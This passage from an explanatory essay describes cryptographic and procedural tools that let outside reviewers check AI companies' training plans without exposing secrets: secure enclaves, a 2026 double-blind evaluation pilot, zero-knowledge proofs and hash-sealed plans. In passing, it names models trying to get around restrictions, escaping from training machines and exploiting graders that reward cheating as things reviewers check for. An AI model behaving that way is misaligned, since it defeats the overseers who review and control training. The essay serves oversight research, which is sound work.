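Researchers found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. The method avoided an extensive legal review because nobody handed over private data.

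A reviewer of an RL run could use similar code to count how many of the run's tasks give the model network access, or how often an earlier model tried to get around a restriction. The company's secret tasks would stay on its server. But the reviewer would have to trust that the server held the complete and genuine records, and the company could reject any question.

The answers can also reveal secrets. Suppose a reviewer asks for the total computation of a company's eleven planned runs, then for the total of all except the largest. Subtracting the second answer from the first gives the size of the largest run. Adding random noise to each answer would prevent this, but it works best for statistics about thousands of people. With only eleven runs, enough noise to hide one run would make the answers nearly useless.

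### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the computer's owner. It lets two parties combine their secrets in one calculation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how a company and an evaluator can use one.

1. One party rents the enclave. This lets it switch the enclave off but gives it no other special power.
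2. The enclave produces a fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a secret key built into the chip. Both parties check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on.
3. The company uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test, each through an encrypted connection.
4. Both parties inspect and approve the code. If some of the code is secret, a program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
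5. The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whoever the parties chose, and shuts down.

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested a way to protect intellectual property during review, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that writing, approving and running the test took about 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Computation took only 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The exercise tested the procedure, but neither side had a real secret to protect.

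In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with harmful requests that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

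This test is the best evidence so far that a company and an outsider can keep secrets from each other during testing. The technical report was written mostly by people who work for Google or OpenMined, but it describes its weaknesses openly. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and removing those parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI had to accept code that no outsider could fully check.

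A more serious limitation is that Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the enclave. An enclave is meant to stay secure unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. In this test, the evaluators had to rely partly on Google to hide their questions from Google. A stronger test would use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

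Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. They cite a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA that enclaves slow computation by less than 5%, but they did not publish the cost of the whole exercise. Larger models will need many chips working together, and the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model's design.

Neither pilot examined a training plan, but an enclave could be useful before a training run. A government might have a secret list of dangerous biological sequences that it can't show a company, and the company might have training data that it won't show the government. An enclave could compare the two and report only whether there was a match.

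### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Ann wants to prove to Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann says whether he swapped them, and they repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be 1 in 1,048,576. Ben becomes convinced that the colours differ without learning what colour either ball is.

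A company could lock in the planned computation for each stage of a run, using a code that hides the figures but prevents later changes. Software would then turn the claim that these figures add up to less than 10²⁶ into a set of equations and prove that the hidden figures satisfy them. A regulator could check the proof and learn only that the total is below the threshold.

Producing such a proof usually takes far more computation than the original sum. This is no problem for a few numbers, but it is a serious one for a claim about an entire training run. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect that these tools will have to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. Bucknall and colleagues also note that two proposals for auditing AI with zero-knowledge proofs let the company see the whole audit, so they protect the company's secrets but not the auditor's.

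The proof also covers only the figures the company entered. If the company plans to use twice as much computation as it declares, the proof will still be valid. A regulator would need independent evidence, such as data centre records, to connect the hidden figures to the actual chips.

### A sealed training plan

A company can also commit to a plan now and reveal it later by using a much cheaper tool, a cryptographic hash. This is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if the file changes even slightly. The company in the earlier example, which plans an RL run on software flaws, could use one as follows.

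1. It writes its plan, *m*, including a rule to stop the run if the model breaks into 30 of the 50 test networks.
2. It generates a long random number, *r*.
3. It calculates the fingerprint *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256.
4. On 1 March, it publishes *c* in a registry that someone else runs and dates.
5. Later, it gives *r* and *m* to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation and compares the result with *c*.

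If the two match, the reviewer knows the company has not altered the plan since 1 March. To change the limit from 30 networks to 35 without anyone noticing, the company would have had to prepare two plans with the same fingerprint. With a sound 256-bit hash, finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

The random number *r* stops outsiders from guessing the plan. Suppose a rival knows the standard form and needs to fill in only the start date (365 options), the amount of computation (100 options) and the stopping rule (50 options). An ordinary computer could calculate the fingerprints of all 1,825,000 possible plans within seconds, but only if the rival also knew *r*.

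A matching fingerprint does not prove that the company followed the plan, because it could have sealed a cautious plan and then trained the model recklessly. To check, a reviewer would have to compare the plan with the training logs. The company could publish a fingerprint of its logs every day, with each fingerprint also covering the previous one, so that it couldn't rewrite the logs later without being detected. But it could still leave something out of the logs.

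Sealing a plan also doesn't prove that it was the company's only plan, and ordinary pre-registration has the same limitation. The company could seal five plans that forecast different numbers of networks the model will enter (0 to 10, 11 to 20, and so on up to 50), then open only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the registry could accept one plan for each run, publish the number of plans each company has sealed, and require the company to open all of them to a reviewer by a fixed date. A company could still seal extra plans elsewhere, but the regulator would ignore those.

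For prior review, the company must still show the board the plan before the run starts. The board could then announce that it had approved the plan with fingerprint *c*. If the company published the plan five years later, when its methods were no longer valuable, anyone could check that it was the plan the board had seen.

### Questions that need an expert

The technical tools work best when the reviewer can write the question down precisely and a short answer is enough.

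| Question about a planned run | Answer needed | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| Will it use more than 10²⁶ operations? | Yes or no | A zero-knowledge proof, checked against data centre records |
| Does the training data contain anything on a secret list of dangerous sequences? | Yes or no | A secure enclave |
| Is this the plan that the board approved? | Yes or no | A published hash |
| How many tasks give the model network access? | A number | Approved code run on hidden data |
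| Could the model escape from the training machines? | An expert's judgement | Security specialists attack the machines on site |
| Will the scoring reward cheating? | An expert's judgement | Reviewers read the tasks and try out the graders |
| Is the forecast of the model's abilities believable? | An expert's judgement | Reviewers study small experiments and earlier forecasts |

Choosing even a yes-or-no question takes expertise. A search for known dangerous sequences will miss a new one, and a count of tasks with network access won't show that one of them matters more than all the others. METR and Redwood could interpret OpenAI's data only after asking its staff how they had put it together, and an enclave would not have shown them that they needed to ask.

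Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing outside researchers. That is fair for the first four questions, at least where the tools can handle the amount of work involved. For the last three, a company can keep its methods secret from rivals and the public, but not from the reviewer. Patent experts and FDA staff read comparable secrets every day, so the risk looks tolerable if reviewers work on site and face real penalties for leaks. The public would still have to trust the reviewers without seeing their evidence.

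Better technology won't help if a company refuses to answer questions. In OpenMined's early trials, the companies had the right to reject any question, and Beers and Toner want laws that would require companies to cooperate with important research. A review board with the power to refuse a run could withhold approval if a company didn't answer, much as the FDA does to get its data.
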